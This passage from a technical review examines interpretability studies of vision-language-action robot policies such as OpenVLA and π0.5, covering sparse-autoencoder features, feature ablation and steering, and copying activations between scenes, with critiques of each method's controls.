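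TopK's better result is mildly reassuring, since Swann and colleagues used that design. But their estimate that 79% of features are interpretable has no comparable baseline. They also trained an autoencoder on a SigLIP encoder that had never seen robot data, and its features lacked bursts tied to events. This suggests that the bursts come from robot training, but it doesn't show how many features would seem interpretable in a partly random dictionary trained on π0.5 itself.

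Results for image encoders are similarly mixed. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that autoencoders made single units respond to more consistent kinds of image. They measured consistency by how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other, and checked this measure against human judgements from a large user study. Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders on individual image patches and got much lower scores on the same measure. Their autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variation in the encoders' outputs, so accurate reconstruction did not make the features easy to understand. They also scored how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a description of the feature, and the two measures of interpretability did not agree.

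Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used altered images to test whether features represent the concepts they are named after. They first matched features to human labels, such as a bird's striped belly, then made pairs of images that differed in only one labelled attribute. If the matched features represent stripes, at least one should switch on when stripes are added, and all should switch off when stripes are removed. A feature that responds only to the background where striped birds usually live would fail. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features often responded less reliably to the altered images, so a good match is not enough to establish what a feature represents. The equivalent test for a feature thought to represent a held object would be to paint a bowl out of the gripper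 in the image while leaving the joint readings unchanged.

Researchers often name a feature from the examples where it is strongest, which can make it seem more specific than it is. One DROID feature, F322, is strongest when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office. Its top examples suggest a memory of that room, but it also responds, more weakly, to chessboards elsewhere. The opposite mistake is also possible, if the strongest examples share a clear theme and the many weaker ones do not. Chiaburu and colleagues guard against this by testing each description on random images as well as on strongly activating images that the language model did not see when writing it. For F165, a similar check would include frames where the feature is weak or off, and count how often an object is between the jaws.

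## Switching off and scaling single features

A feature can be labeled accurately and still have no effect on the robot's behavior. To test whether a policy depends on a feature, researchers change the feature's value during a rollout and watch what the robot does. They can set it to zero, multiply it by a constant, or clamp it (hold it at a fixed value). They can also add the feature's direction to the activations at a chosen strength. Zeroing and scaling have no effect while the feature is already zero, but clamping and adding can activate it at any time.

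Any large enough change to the activations will disrupt a rollout, so testing a feature by switching it off or scaling it requires controls. Making the same edit to randomly chosen features shows whether the choice of feature matters. But many features are weak, and removing one hardly changes the activations, so a stricter control moves the activations in a random direction by the same distance as the original edit.

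Ahmed and colleagues clamped movement features in OpenVLA and used random features and random directions as controls. The successful clamps moved the arm 5 to 22 cm along the named axis within 20 steps. The controls raised the share of steps in the named direction by at most 8 percentage points.

### Finding key moments from the arm's motion

Closed-loop tests take too long to run on every feature in a dictionary of thousands. Jin and colleagues narrowed the choice to features that change at key moments of a task, and they identified those moments without using the features.

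They used Automatic Waypoint Extraction, an existing method that approximates the gripper's path with straight lines. It uses as few points as possible while keeping the lines within a set distance of the true path at every time step. If the gripper descends to a bowl, rises and then moves across to a plate, the waypoints fall at the start, the bowl, the top of the lift and the plate. Rollouts averaged about four to seven waypoints, depending on the LIBERO suite.

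The researchers then grouped similar waypoints from different rollouts of the same task. They compared waypoints by the surrounding camera frames, the state of the arm and gripper, and the share of the rollout that had passed, because a grasp and a release can happen at nearly the same position. They kept a group as a recurring event if it appeared in at least half of the task's rollouts. This left 35 to 61 events per suite, or roughly four to six per task. They used a vision-language model to give OpenVLA's events readable names, but did not use the names to choose features.

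This way of dividing a task misses some events that matter for visual features. If the bowl slips out of the gripper during transport and the arm carries on, the path doesn't bend, so no waypoint marks the slip. A feature that responds to the loss of the object would get no credit for it. The same is true of a switch from one object to another along the same path.

To score a feature, Jin and colleagues compared its activity in the five steps before and after each waypoint with three templates. One is a pulse that peaks at the waypoint, one a step up and one a step down. Each template *q* has an average of zero and a length of one, and the score is

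*s* = max( 0, Σ *q*(δ) *z*(*t* + δ) )

where *z* is the feature's activity and δ runs over the steps of the window. With a window of only five steps, the step-up template is (−0.55, −0.55, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37). A feature that goes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 scores 1.10 on it and 0.36 on the pulse. A feature that stays at 1 throughout scores zero on all three, and so does one that stays at 100. The score therefore rewards change at the event and ignores constant activity, however strong. A feature's final score is an average over events, using the best template for each event in each rollout.

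For comparison, the researchers also ranked features by their average activity near events and by their average activity over whole rollouts. A fourth group consisted of random features that were active at least once.

### Why a good reconstruction can stop the robot

A straightforward way to edit a feature is to encode the activations, change the feature, and replace the original activations with the decoder's output. This also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Jin and colleagues measured the damage from this loss by substituting reconstructions without editing any features.

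At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. At layer 31, the last layer, the reconstruction explained 99.5%, and the policy still succeeded 34.8% of the time. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% at every layer tested.

Variance explained is a poor guide to how well a reconstruction preserves a policy's behavior, because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of its effect on the action. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1,000 along a direction that doesn't affect the arm command and a variance of 1 along the direction that determines it. A reconstruction that keeps only the first direction explains 1,000/1,001 of the variance, or 99.9%, but loses the information that determines where the arm moves.

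OpenVLA is especially vulnerable because its actions are discrete, so a small error can change an action to a different value. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which small errors shift only slightly. In OpenVLA's failed rollouts, the actions typically fell to near zero. The arm then stopped, the next image looked the same as the last, and the policy produced another near-zero action.

Grant and colleagues averaged the activations of π0.5's 50 action tokens before reconstructing them, and the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% even though the reconstruction explained over 95% of the variance. Averaging had erased the differences between steps in the action chunk. One remedy is to train the autoencoder with a heavier penalty on errors that would change the action. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports that an autoencoder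 trained this way explained less variance but better preserved the policy's action probabilities.

Jin and colleagues avoided the problem by adding only the difference that the edit makes:

*h*′ = *h* + Dec(*z*′) − Dec(*z*)

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* holds its feature values, *z*′ holds the edited values and Dec is the decoder. Multiplying a single feature's value *zᵢ* by α changes the activation by (α − 1) *zᵢ dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the feature's direction.

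Take an activation of (3, 1) that the autoencoder reconstructs as (2.9, 0.8). One feature has the value 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), so it contributes (1.2, 1.6). Setting it to zero gives

*h*′ = (3, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (1.8, −0.6)

The activation still includes the reconstruction error of (0.1, 0.2), because neither term of the difference contains it. Multiplying the feature by 1.5 instead gives (3.6, 1.8).

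### Removing one feature at a time

The researchers tested the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5. They removed one feature at a time for the whole rollout, with five rollouts of every task. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, with the range over four layers for each part of π0.5.

| Part of the policy | Best timing at events | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
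|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, backbone | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

The results on OpenVLA give the clearest support for choosing features by timing. Removing features that changed at events lowered performance much more than removing features that were just active, and the top three accounted for nearly all of the drop. In one example, removing a feature left the arm unable to locate, grasp or place a box of cream cheese.

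In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the task, including features ranked without reference to events. The action expert therefore needs its strongest features, but this reveals little about what those features mean, because removing a necessary part can stop the task whatever that part does.

Even in OpenVLA, the features were not specific to the tasks where Jin and colleagues found them. In a further test on LIBERO-10, they took the best feature for an event in one task and removed it in that task and in another. Success fell by 17.8 points in the first task and 17.3 in the second. They suggest that many of these features are involved in movements common to all the tasks, such as reaching or grasping. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if removing the features degraded the policy in general.

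Removing a feature during only part of a rollout gives a better idea of when it matters. Jin and colleagues did this on 12 tasks, removing one action-expert feature from π0.5 in rollouts that began from positions where the policy normally succeeds.

| When the feature was off | Success rate |
|---|---|
| last 10 steps before the usual completion | 83.9% |
| last 30 steps before the usual completion | 71.1% |
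| an earlier 30 steps | 58.3% |
| whole rollout | 16.7% |
| random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Removing a feature during the earlier window hurt performance more than removing it during the final window of equal length. This difference can't be attributed to the stage alone, because the researchers placed the earlier window where the feature was most active, so the edit was probably larger. Results also varied widely by task. One task had 100% success with its feature removed throughout the rollout, while another fell to zero when the feature was off for only the earlier 30 steps.

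### Edits of equal size

Random features are a weak control in these experiments, because a feature near the top of an activity ranking contributes more to the activations than a random one. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison on 20 tasks. They reduced the best-timed feature to 60% of its value and measured how far this moved the activations at each step. They then moved the activations the same distance along directions obtained without an autoencoder.

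| Direction of the edit | π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | OpenVLA, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| autoencoder feature | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| principal component | 79.5% | 73.0% |
| single unit | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| random direction | 89.0% | 70.5% |

In π0.5, the autoencoder feature did the most damage, but its 2.5-point lead over a principal component (one of the directions along which the activations vary most) is within the uncertainty of the test. The difference from the random direction is more convincing, and it may understate the feature's advantage because the researchers picked the best-timed of 64 random directions for each task.

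In OpenVLA, no edit of this size had a clear effect. The comparison therefore does not show whether the 19.2-point drop from removing features completely is specific to those features' directions or would follow from an equally large edit in any direction.

The features also depend on the training run. When the researchers retrained the autoencoders from different random seeds, at most two of the top five features matched between any two runs. Removing the top features of each new dictionary for π0.5's action expert still cut success by at least 67 points, so the action expert's fragility is more reproducible than the identity of any one feature.

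### Changing how the robot moves

Jin and colleagues also looked for changes that don't show up in success rates, by measuring how high π0.5 lifted a bowl while they scaled features in layer 5 of the action expert. They tested six features on each of two tasks, three taken from the rankings and three chosen at random.

Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the bowl an average of 6.1 cm higher than usual, and the robot completed all 30 trials. On the other task, a different feature added 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. Both changes are large enough to be useful. But the feature that added 6.1 cm was one of the random ones, so a feature evidently doesn't need good timing at events to control height, and looking for good timing may not help much in finding features that do.

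Picking the best of six features also tends to exaggerate the effect. A follow-up on new starting positions, with other features and dictionaries, found a much smaller effect. Amplifying one feature by 1.5 raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than no edit did, and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature did. For a milk carton, the chosen feature did no better than a random one.

The researchers trained π0.5 on a physical arm to approach either red or yellow chips, depending on the instruction, and varied which colour was on which side. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert left the gripper farther from the requested chips, while the results for earlier layers were noisier. Such a feature could represent the chips' colour, their position or the reaching movement, because weakening any of these might leave the arm short of its target. The researchers kept the edits small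 because strong ones had made the simulated arm unstable. In simulation, success went from near zero to normal over a narrow range of α, so there is little room for error on real hardware.

### Steering with vocabulary words

Training an autoencoder takes a large set of recorded activations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found directions to edit using only the policy's existing weights. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

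FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) *wᵢ*

The weights *fᵢ* depend on the input *x*, but the value vectors *wᵢ* are the same for every input. These vectors lie in the same space as the network's final output, so a researcher can compare each one with the model's vocabulary and list the words that match it best. One vector might match "slow", "slowly" and "slowest". To steer the policy, the researchers fix the weights of a small group of related vectors at a constant such as 10.

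These vocabulary words come from the pretrained vision-language model and might not survive training on robot actions. Häon and colleagues inspected ten random value vectors from each layer of π0 and found recognisable groups of words at similar rates before and after robot training.

In simulation, they clamped groups of 10 or 20 vectors in OpenVLA while it performed LIBERO-Long tasks. The arm moved 27.7% farther per step on average with "fast" groups clamped than with "slow" ones. They also clamped "up" vectors in early, late or all layers. Clamping them in early layers had little effect, while clamping them in late layers had nearly as much effect as clamping them in all layers. However, they measured this effect along the y axis, which is normally horizontal in LIBERO. The result therefore shows that the vectors move the arm, but it is weak evidence that they mean "up".

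The tests on a physical arm used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Training included low, medium and high lifts of a toy penguin, all with the same instruction. Clamping six "low" vectors produced the lowest lifts over ten rollouts and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Clamping random vectors had little effect. Clamping the "high" vectors also had little effect, perhaps because the policy lifted the toy high by default.

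The speed test followed the same pattern, in that "slow" had an effect but "fast" did not. However, the arm executed only the unmodified policy's actions in this test, and the researchers compared the movements that each edited version would have made next. The speed test therefore tested single predictions, and only the height task provides evidence of control during a physical rollout.

Jin and colleagues tried the method with colour words on their chip task. Clamping "red" or "yellow" vectors in π0.5's backbone did not reliably draw the arm to that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. The findings on height and speed concerned a different policy and a property of the movement itself, so this result doesn't contradict them. To approach red chips, the policy must also connect the word with something in the image, and activating the word's vector may not be enough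 to do that.

### Necessary or sufficient

Removing a feature tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while adding one tests whether it is enough to cause the behaviour. The small effects of removing features from π0.5's backbone therefore need not conflict with Swann and colleagues' work, where adding a single backbone feature made the arm hover above an object. The two tests give different results when a network carries the same information in several features. They also differ when an action needs several features at once, as this toy example with two features shows.

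| The gripper closes when | Remove A while both are on | Add A while both are off |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is on | it still closes | it closes |
| A and B are both on | it no longer closes | it stays open |

The backbone's features may be redundant, as in the first row. To look for redundancy, Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active backbone features at once. At the first layer, success fell to about 51% on average, and on LIBERO-Goal it fell from 97.8% to 8%. This supports redundancy but doesn't prove it, because removing 16 features also disturbs the backbone more than removing one.

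The effect shrank at later layers, with success rates of about 85% at layer 5, 93% at layer 11 and 98% at layer 16. Besides redundancy, one reason is that the action expert draws on every backbone layer, so an edit at layer 16 leaves nearly all of its input intact. The features there could still be important even though editing them barely changed behaviour.

The two experiments also differ in the size of the edit. Removing a feature can subtract only as much of it as is present, whereas Swann and colleagues chose how much to add. An addition may push the activations beyond their range in ordinary rollouts, where it can cause a behaviour that the feature never causes on its own.

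The bowl-lifting feature from the follow-up looks more like the second row. Setting it to zero lowered the bowl's maximum height by 14 cm and made all 30 trials fail. Amplifying it under an unrelated instruction did not make the robot lift the bowl higher. But scaling can't switch on an inactive feature, so adding the feature's direction would be a better test of whether it can start a lift.

A policy can also depend on a feature without responding to it in the expected direction. Ahmed and colleagues found that clamping π0.5's feature for movement along +*x* pushed the arm the other way. They then calculated which change in the activations would move the arm along +*x*, and found that many of the features closest to this change accompanied movement along −*x*. Clamping one of these features raised the share of steps along +*x* from 36% to 100% but lowered task success from 100% to zero,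 so controlling one movement precisely can still make the task fail.

### Which of these features are visual

Most of the features with large effects probably concern movement. The features in the action expert and in OpenVLA's last layer are close to the output, and Häon and colleagues chose their features by words for speed and height. Ahmed and colleagues also found features that mark objects in the image. One in π0.5 marked basket patches with a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for a guess based on the patch's position. But they clamped only features for movements and other upcoming actions, so their experiments don't show whether the policy uses the basket feature.

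*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* separates words, images and positions more directly. In its steering experiments, MolmoAct2, another VLA, received an instruction to pick up one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers looked for the smallest set of features that would redirect the arm to the other object, and edited those features in three places.

The researchers replaced two to four features at the object's name in the instruction with their values for the other name. At the 63 image tokens covering the table, they had to replace 16 to 36 features with values from a mirrored scene. Near the output, changing about one feature that represented the target's position was enough. Replacing the image features reproduced 85% to 97% of the shift in planned movement caused by copying all the activations at that layer.

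The image edit is the most direct evidence here that changing visual features changes the action. It needed many more features than the other interventions, which suggests that no single feature held the object's location. The test also covered only the first planned movement. Once the arm moves, the relevant patches change, so the edit would have to be updated to match.

In closed-loop tests of the word features, the objects and basket were in new positions every time. With an average of 2.3 features edited, the robot reached for the substituted object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. The edit changed which object the policy targeted, and the unedited image must have supplied that object's location. A single-feature experiment can therefore show that a policy uses vision even when the edited feature is a word.

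In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with features from image tokens alone. They studied rollouts where the robot behaved as if it had completed a stage when it hadn't, for example by closing its gripper on air and carrying nothing to the plate. They looked for features that were stronger in these failures than in successes or other failures, and recorded which region of the image each feature was active in. Other features were strongly active during successful stages but showed little activity during falsely completed ones.

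Lee and colleagues selected features whose activity differs between real and empty grasps, so this difference is expected in the same rollouts. A feature that is active only in the real grasp is still a good candidate for representing the held object. To test whether the features affect behavior, they retrained the policy to weaken five features linked to false stages and strengthen five linked to success. The share of OpenVLA rollouts with a false stage fell from 70% to 44%, and task success rose from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, the share fell from 40% to 23%, and success rose from 42% to 54%.

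Location in the image seemed to matter. Choosing features by their activity in particular regions gave an average success rate of 56.2% across the two policies, compared with 42.7% for choosing them by their average activity over the whole image. But retraining can change much more in a policy than ten features, and the paper doesn't report retraining on random features for comparison.

Features on image tokens are also less purely visual in π0.5 than in OpenVLA. OpenVLA's image tokens can use information only from the image, while π0.5's also exchange information with the instruction and the joint readings. A π0.5 feature that marks an empty grasp could therefore be responding to the reading for the gap between the gripper's fingers.

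Grant and colleagues raise a more general objection to single-feature edits. In training, an object and its usual location go together, so a feature for the object is also a feature for the location, and steering it can't show which of them guides the arm. The objection applies to most of the LIBERO experiments, where the bowl is nearly always where it was in training, but not to the MolmoAct2 experiment, where the objects changed position between trials and the robot still found them.

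## Copying activations from one scene into another

Copying activations from one scene into another can help determine whether a feature represents an object or the place where the object stood in training, which editing a single feature can't do. The researcher records activations during one task, writes them into the policy while the cameras show a different scene, and checks whether the arm goes to the objects in view or to the places in the recording.

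Grant and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. The current version of their paper, from November 2026, covers six policies and more than 420,000 rollouts. In an early workshop abstract, they reported about 25,000 rollouts of three policies and said that copying activations from one task to another always failed. They have since measured where the arm goes when the task fails, and in π0.5 the failures follow a clear pattern.

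### Measuring which path the arm takes

For π0.5, the researchers ran a source task in its own scene and saved the outputs of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every policy call. They then set up the scene and instruction of a second task, the destination task, and replaced the live outputs of those two layers with the saved ones. The cameras and backbone kept working normally.

The override rate measures how often the arm follows the source task. If *a* is the action after copying, the comparison is

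Δ = cos(*a*, *a*₍source₎) − cos(*a*, *a*₍destination₎)

where the other two actions come from ordinary rollouts of each task. The main version of the rate drops near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05, and reports the share of the remaining cases in which Δ is positive.

Dropping near-ties can greatly change the override rate. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, 48 clearly favour the source, 2 clearly favour the destination and 50 are near-ties, 10 of which lean slightly towards the source. The override rate is 96% (48/50) without the near-ties and 58% (58/100) with them.

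The table gives both versions for five VLAs. Three are new here: X-VLA (about a billion parameters), SmolVLA (smaller than X-VLA), and GR00T N1.5 (an earlier version of GR00T N1.7).

| Policy | Rollouts | Override rate without near-ties | With near-ties | Destination task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
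| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

How near-ties are handled affects the X-VLA result but not the π0.5 result. GR00T's 6.7% comes from comparing the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded action. Only 5.6% of those comparisons were near-ties, so most of the drop from 57.0% must come from the change of measure. Copying reliably stopped GR00T from doing the destination task but did not reliably make it do the source task. The sixth policy, ACT, provides no evidence either way because copying did not change its actions.

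Writing random directions of the same length into π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% in 200 rollouts, close to the 50% expected by chance. The copied activations are very unusual for the scene they enter, but the random ones are at least as unusual and don't produce the source task. The effect in π0.5 therefore depends on what the copied activations contain. SmolVLA's overall override rate is close to chance, but it rises to 78.6% when the copying is limited to the action expert.

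A rate near 100% doesn't mean the arm carried out the source task's stages in order. In another test on π0.5, with 54 rollouts per condition, the rate was 100% with the recorded steps in order and 87% with them shuffled. A shuffled recording may contain the grasp before the approach, so the rate partly reflects a general tendency towards the source task's movements. Judged by the shape of the whole path, a stricter measure, π0.5 was closer to the source task in 90.7% of LIBERO-Goal rollouts but only 45.8% of 24 LIBERO-10 rollouts. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower figure to rollouts that ended early.

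### The physical test

The researchers retrained π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial arm, using 335 human-operated episodes of seven tasks. The retrained model succeeded in 76.2% of ordinary trials. They then copied activations in both directions between two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| What the researchers wrote into the policy | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
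|---|---|---|
| activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| random direction of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials that did not count as moving the toy, the arm still began by reaching for it, then failed to grasp its soft body.

In the test with moved objects, the same copying sent the arm back to the recorded position in all 50 trials, while the unedited policy reached the object at its new position, 10 to 15 cm away. When the researchers swapped two blocks, copying the activations made the arm stack them smoothly in the wrong order.

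Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed places in the workspace rather than to visible objects. They suggest this is why such policies fail when objects move.

### Why a copied plan returns to the recorded place

The 50 trials are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look, because of where the researchers copied the activations. Starting from random numbers ε, π0.5 adds a tenth of a velocity *vₖ*, computed from the last layer's output, at each of its ten refinement steps. The recorded action was

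*a*₍source₎ = ε₍source₎ + (1/10) Σ *vₖ*

Replacing the last layer's output fixes every *vₖ* at its recorded value, whatever the cameras show. The new action is then

*a* = ε₍new₎ + (1/10) Σ *vₖ* = *a*₍source₎ + (ε₍new₎ − ε₍source₎)

If the new run starts from the same random numbers, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the recorded random numbers on the physical arm. The arm effectively replayed the recorded action, so it would have gone to the old position regardless of how well the policy normally tracks objects.

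A toy policy that locates the bowl perfectly and commands the arm to move to it shows the problem. When the bowl is 30 cm away, the command is 30 cm. If the bowl moves to 40 cm and a researcher copies the old command into the last layer, the arm moves 30 cm and the gripper closes 10 cm short of the bowl. The test would label this policy coordinate-bound even though it follows the bowl without error.

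The experiment shows that the last layers of the action expert hold a detailed plan of the coming movement, but it doesn't show what the visual layers represent. The unedited policy succeeded when the object was moved 10 to 15 cm, which suggests that the visual layers supply the object's current position for moves of that size.

It is also unclear whether the plan specifies a place to reach or a series of movements. π0.5's simulated actions are small displacements, so replaying them leads to the same place only from the same starting pose. Starting the arm 5 cm to one side would distinguish the two possibilities. Grant and colleagues also propose shifting the whole simulated world to see whether the movement shifts with it, but they have not run this test.

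Most of the simulated rollouts used new random numbers, which added an error to every action. In two examples, the error measured 2.18 and 3.73, compared with 1.03 for the action. In another test, the researchers blended the live and copied activations. At half strength, 34 of 35 rollouts already followed the source task, with an average cosine of 0.71 to the recorded actions, but at full strength the cosine was only 0.55. The added error may explain this drop, since the policy could perhaps correct some of it when half of the live activations were still in place.

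*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns about this kind of problem more generally. Interpretability tools built for language models rely on assumptions, such as that one pass through the network produces each output. If a VLA breaks one of these assumptions, the tools can still produce plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing.

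### Object or place, with the plan left free

A fairer test leaves the action expert free to respond to the images. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) copied only the activations of the instruction's tokens in π0. Li averaged these at each layer over 20 demonstrations of a task, then added the averages to the policy's activations while it ran with a blank instruction. Success rose from 28% to 94% on LIBERO-Object, from 16% to 82% on LIBERO-Goal and from 23% to 81% on LIBERO-Spatial.

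Li then separated objects from their usual places. In one scene, a carton of orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle stood elsewhere within reach. The arm picked up the orange juice when Li used the instruction's words and activations from a wine-bottle task. This is better evidence than the physical playback that π0 can treat "wine bottle" as a place, because the visual input was live and the bottle was visible.

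In LIBERO-Object, the target is always in one of two positions. Li replaced the ten instructions with two, "pick up the cream cheese" for one position and "pick up the alphabet soup" for the other. π0 still succeeded in 94% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 99%. When Li moved the targets to new positions, both policies and two others scored zero.

The two-instruction result means different things for different policies. π0 needs the instruction on this suite, so it probably associated each name with a position. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 96% of the time with no instruction, according to Grant and colleagues, so it may have ignored the wrong name.

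The effect of the object's name on π0.5 is less settled. Grant and colleagues changed the name in 220 LIBERO-Object rollouts and found no statistically significant difference in where the gripper finished. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues moved objects, π0.5 mostly went to where the named object had been in training.

In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which stages fail when objects move, but they did not edit activations. In some rollouts, a conventional controller that knew the objects' true positions carried out part of the task and π0.5 did the rest. The table gives π0.5's success rates when objects had swapped places and when the instruction named a new target, with 390 rollouts per setting.

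| Stages the controller carried out | Lifted the target, objects swapped | Lifted the target, new target | Completed the task, objects swapped | Completed the task, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.3% | 40.0% | – | – |
| approach | 93.1% | 91.5% | 42.3% | – |
| approach and transport | – | – | 68.5% | 77.7% |
| approach, transport and lowering | – | – | 71.5% | 86.9% |

π0.5 usually grasped the object below the gripper. If its whole movement were tied to fixed places, it should have left the new position and returned to the old one. It failed mainly during the long movements, first to the object and then to the object's destination.

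This doesn't prove that π0.5 aligned its gripper by sight. The controller had already put the gripper above the object, so π0.5 might have needed only to lower the gripper and close the fingers. Moving the object a few centimetres after the controller hands over would show whether π0.5 adjusts to the new position.

### Goals in the backbone, movements in the action expert

Grant and colleagues propose that in policies with two networks, the backbone selects the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates of the movement.

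The best evidence for the backbone's half comes from an edit that restores a missing instruction. The researchers tested π0.5 on ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, where the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal. They replaced the instruction with a string of meaningless function words of the same length, then edited the activations at those words in one early layer, using activations recorded with the true instruction.

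| Condition | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| true instruction | 139 of 150 |
| filler words, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| filler words, average activations from the true instruction | 137 of 150 |
| filler words, a single added direction | 113 of 150 |
| filler words, random direction | 6 of 150 |
| filler words, edit from another task | 2 of 150 |

Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. The edit supplies a missing goal in a scene where the policy can already achieve that goal. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the edit can override a competing instruction. In π0.5 the edit also acts on the instruction's tokens, so the result shows how the backbone passes on the instruction but not how it recognises the object.

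The evidence for the claim about the action expert is more mixed. Copying activations into SmolVLA's expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while copying them into its backbone mostly made the arm stall. Probes also recovered much more of the robot's state from the expert than from the backbone. But we would expect both results from a network that produces the movement, whether it stores fixed coordinates or computes new ones from each image.

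The division is not sharp in π0.5, where a classifier identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy at the backbone's best layer and 66.4% at the expert's. In one test, the researchers copied only the 20 dimensions of the expert's last layer that best distinguished goals, and the policy still completed its original task in most cases. They take this as evidence that goals and movements occupy separate parts of the layer. However, copying 15 dimensions linked to movement did equally little harm, so both edits may have been too small to matter.

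Wulff and Cangelosi also found that the instruction affects the expert. They changed the instruction, then restored the original activations one expert layer at a time and measured the effect on the predicted movement. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the earliest layers and some later ones. They used recorded moments rather than rollouts, so the results don't show whether these effects would change the outcome of a task. A fast approximation of the method had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact version in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.09 in π0.5.

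How much a policy needs the instruction depends on the scene. Grant and colleagues wrote in their early abstract that "vision completely dominates language" and that policies did as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one, but the current figures are quite different.

| Policy and suite | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
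| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 100% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Object | 89.2% | 0% |

π0.5 needs an instruction but doesn't always follow its meaning. When the researchers put "do not" in front of the task, it completed the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts.

Copying backbone activations from normal runs into runs with an empty instruction recovered 88% of the success π0.5 had lost on LIBERO-Goal. The paper's early abstract describes the copied activations as visual, but π0.5's image tokens also carry information from the instruction, so the recovery doesn't show that the image alone was enough.

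### Averaging over action tokens

Averaging π0.5's action tokens makes nearly every task fail, even when the reconstruction is accurate. Grant and colleagues tested whether this also happens in other policies by training two kinds of sparse autoencoder on each of five policies. One kind reconstructs each token separately, while the other reconstructs the average of the tokens and writes the same vector back to every position. The table gives success rates averaged over layers.

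| Policy | Unedited | Each token separately | Average of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Grant and colleagues suggest that in π0.5, averaging erased the distinctions between approach, interaction with the object and completion.

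That is plausible, because a chunk of 50 actions can span more than one stage. But averaging also removes differences within a stage. During a single approach, the arm may need to move quickly at first and slow down near the bowl, and identical tokens can't easily represent both speeds. To separate the two effects, a researcher could average tokens only within each stage. If the success rate recovered, the differences between stages would be mainly what the policy needs.

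In another experiment, the researchers made the activations of neighbouring time steps harder to tell apart by adding a training term that rewards the autoencoder for giving consecutive steps similar features. In one layer of π0.5, the cosine similarity between consecutive steps rose from 0.86 to 0.997. The average success rate fell from 81.3% to 71.5%, and on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 it fell from 70.3% to 46.7%. Small changes between steps evidently carry information that the policy needs, especially in long tasks.

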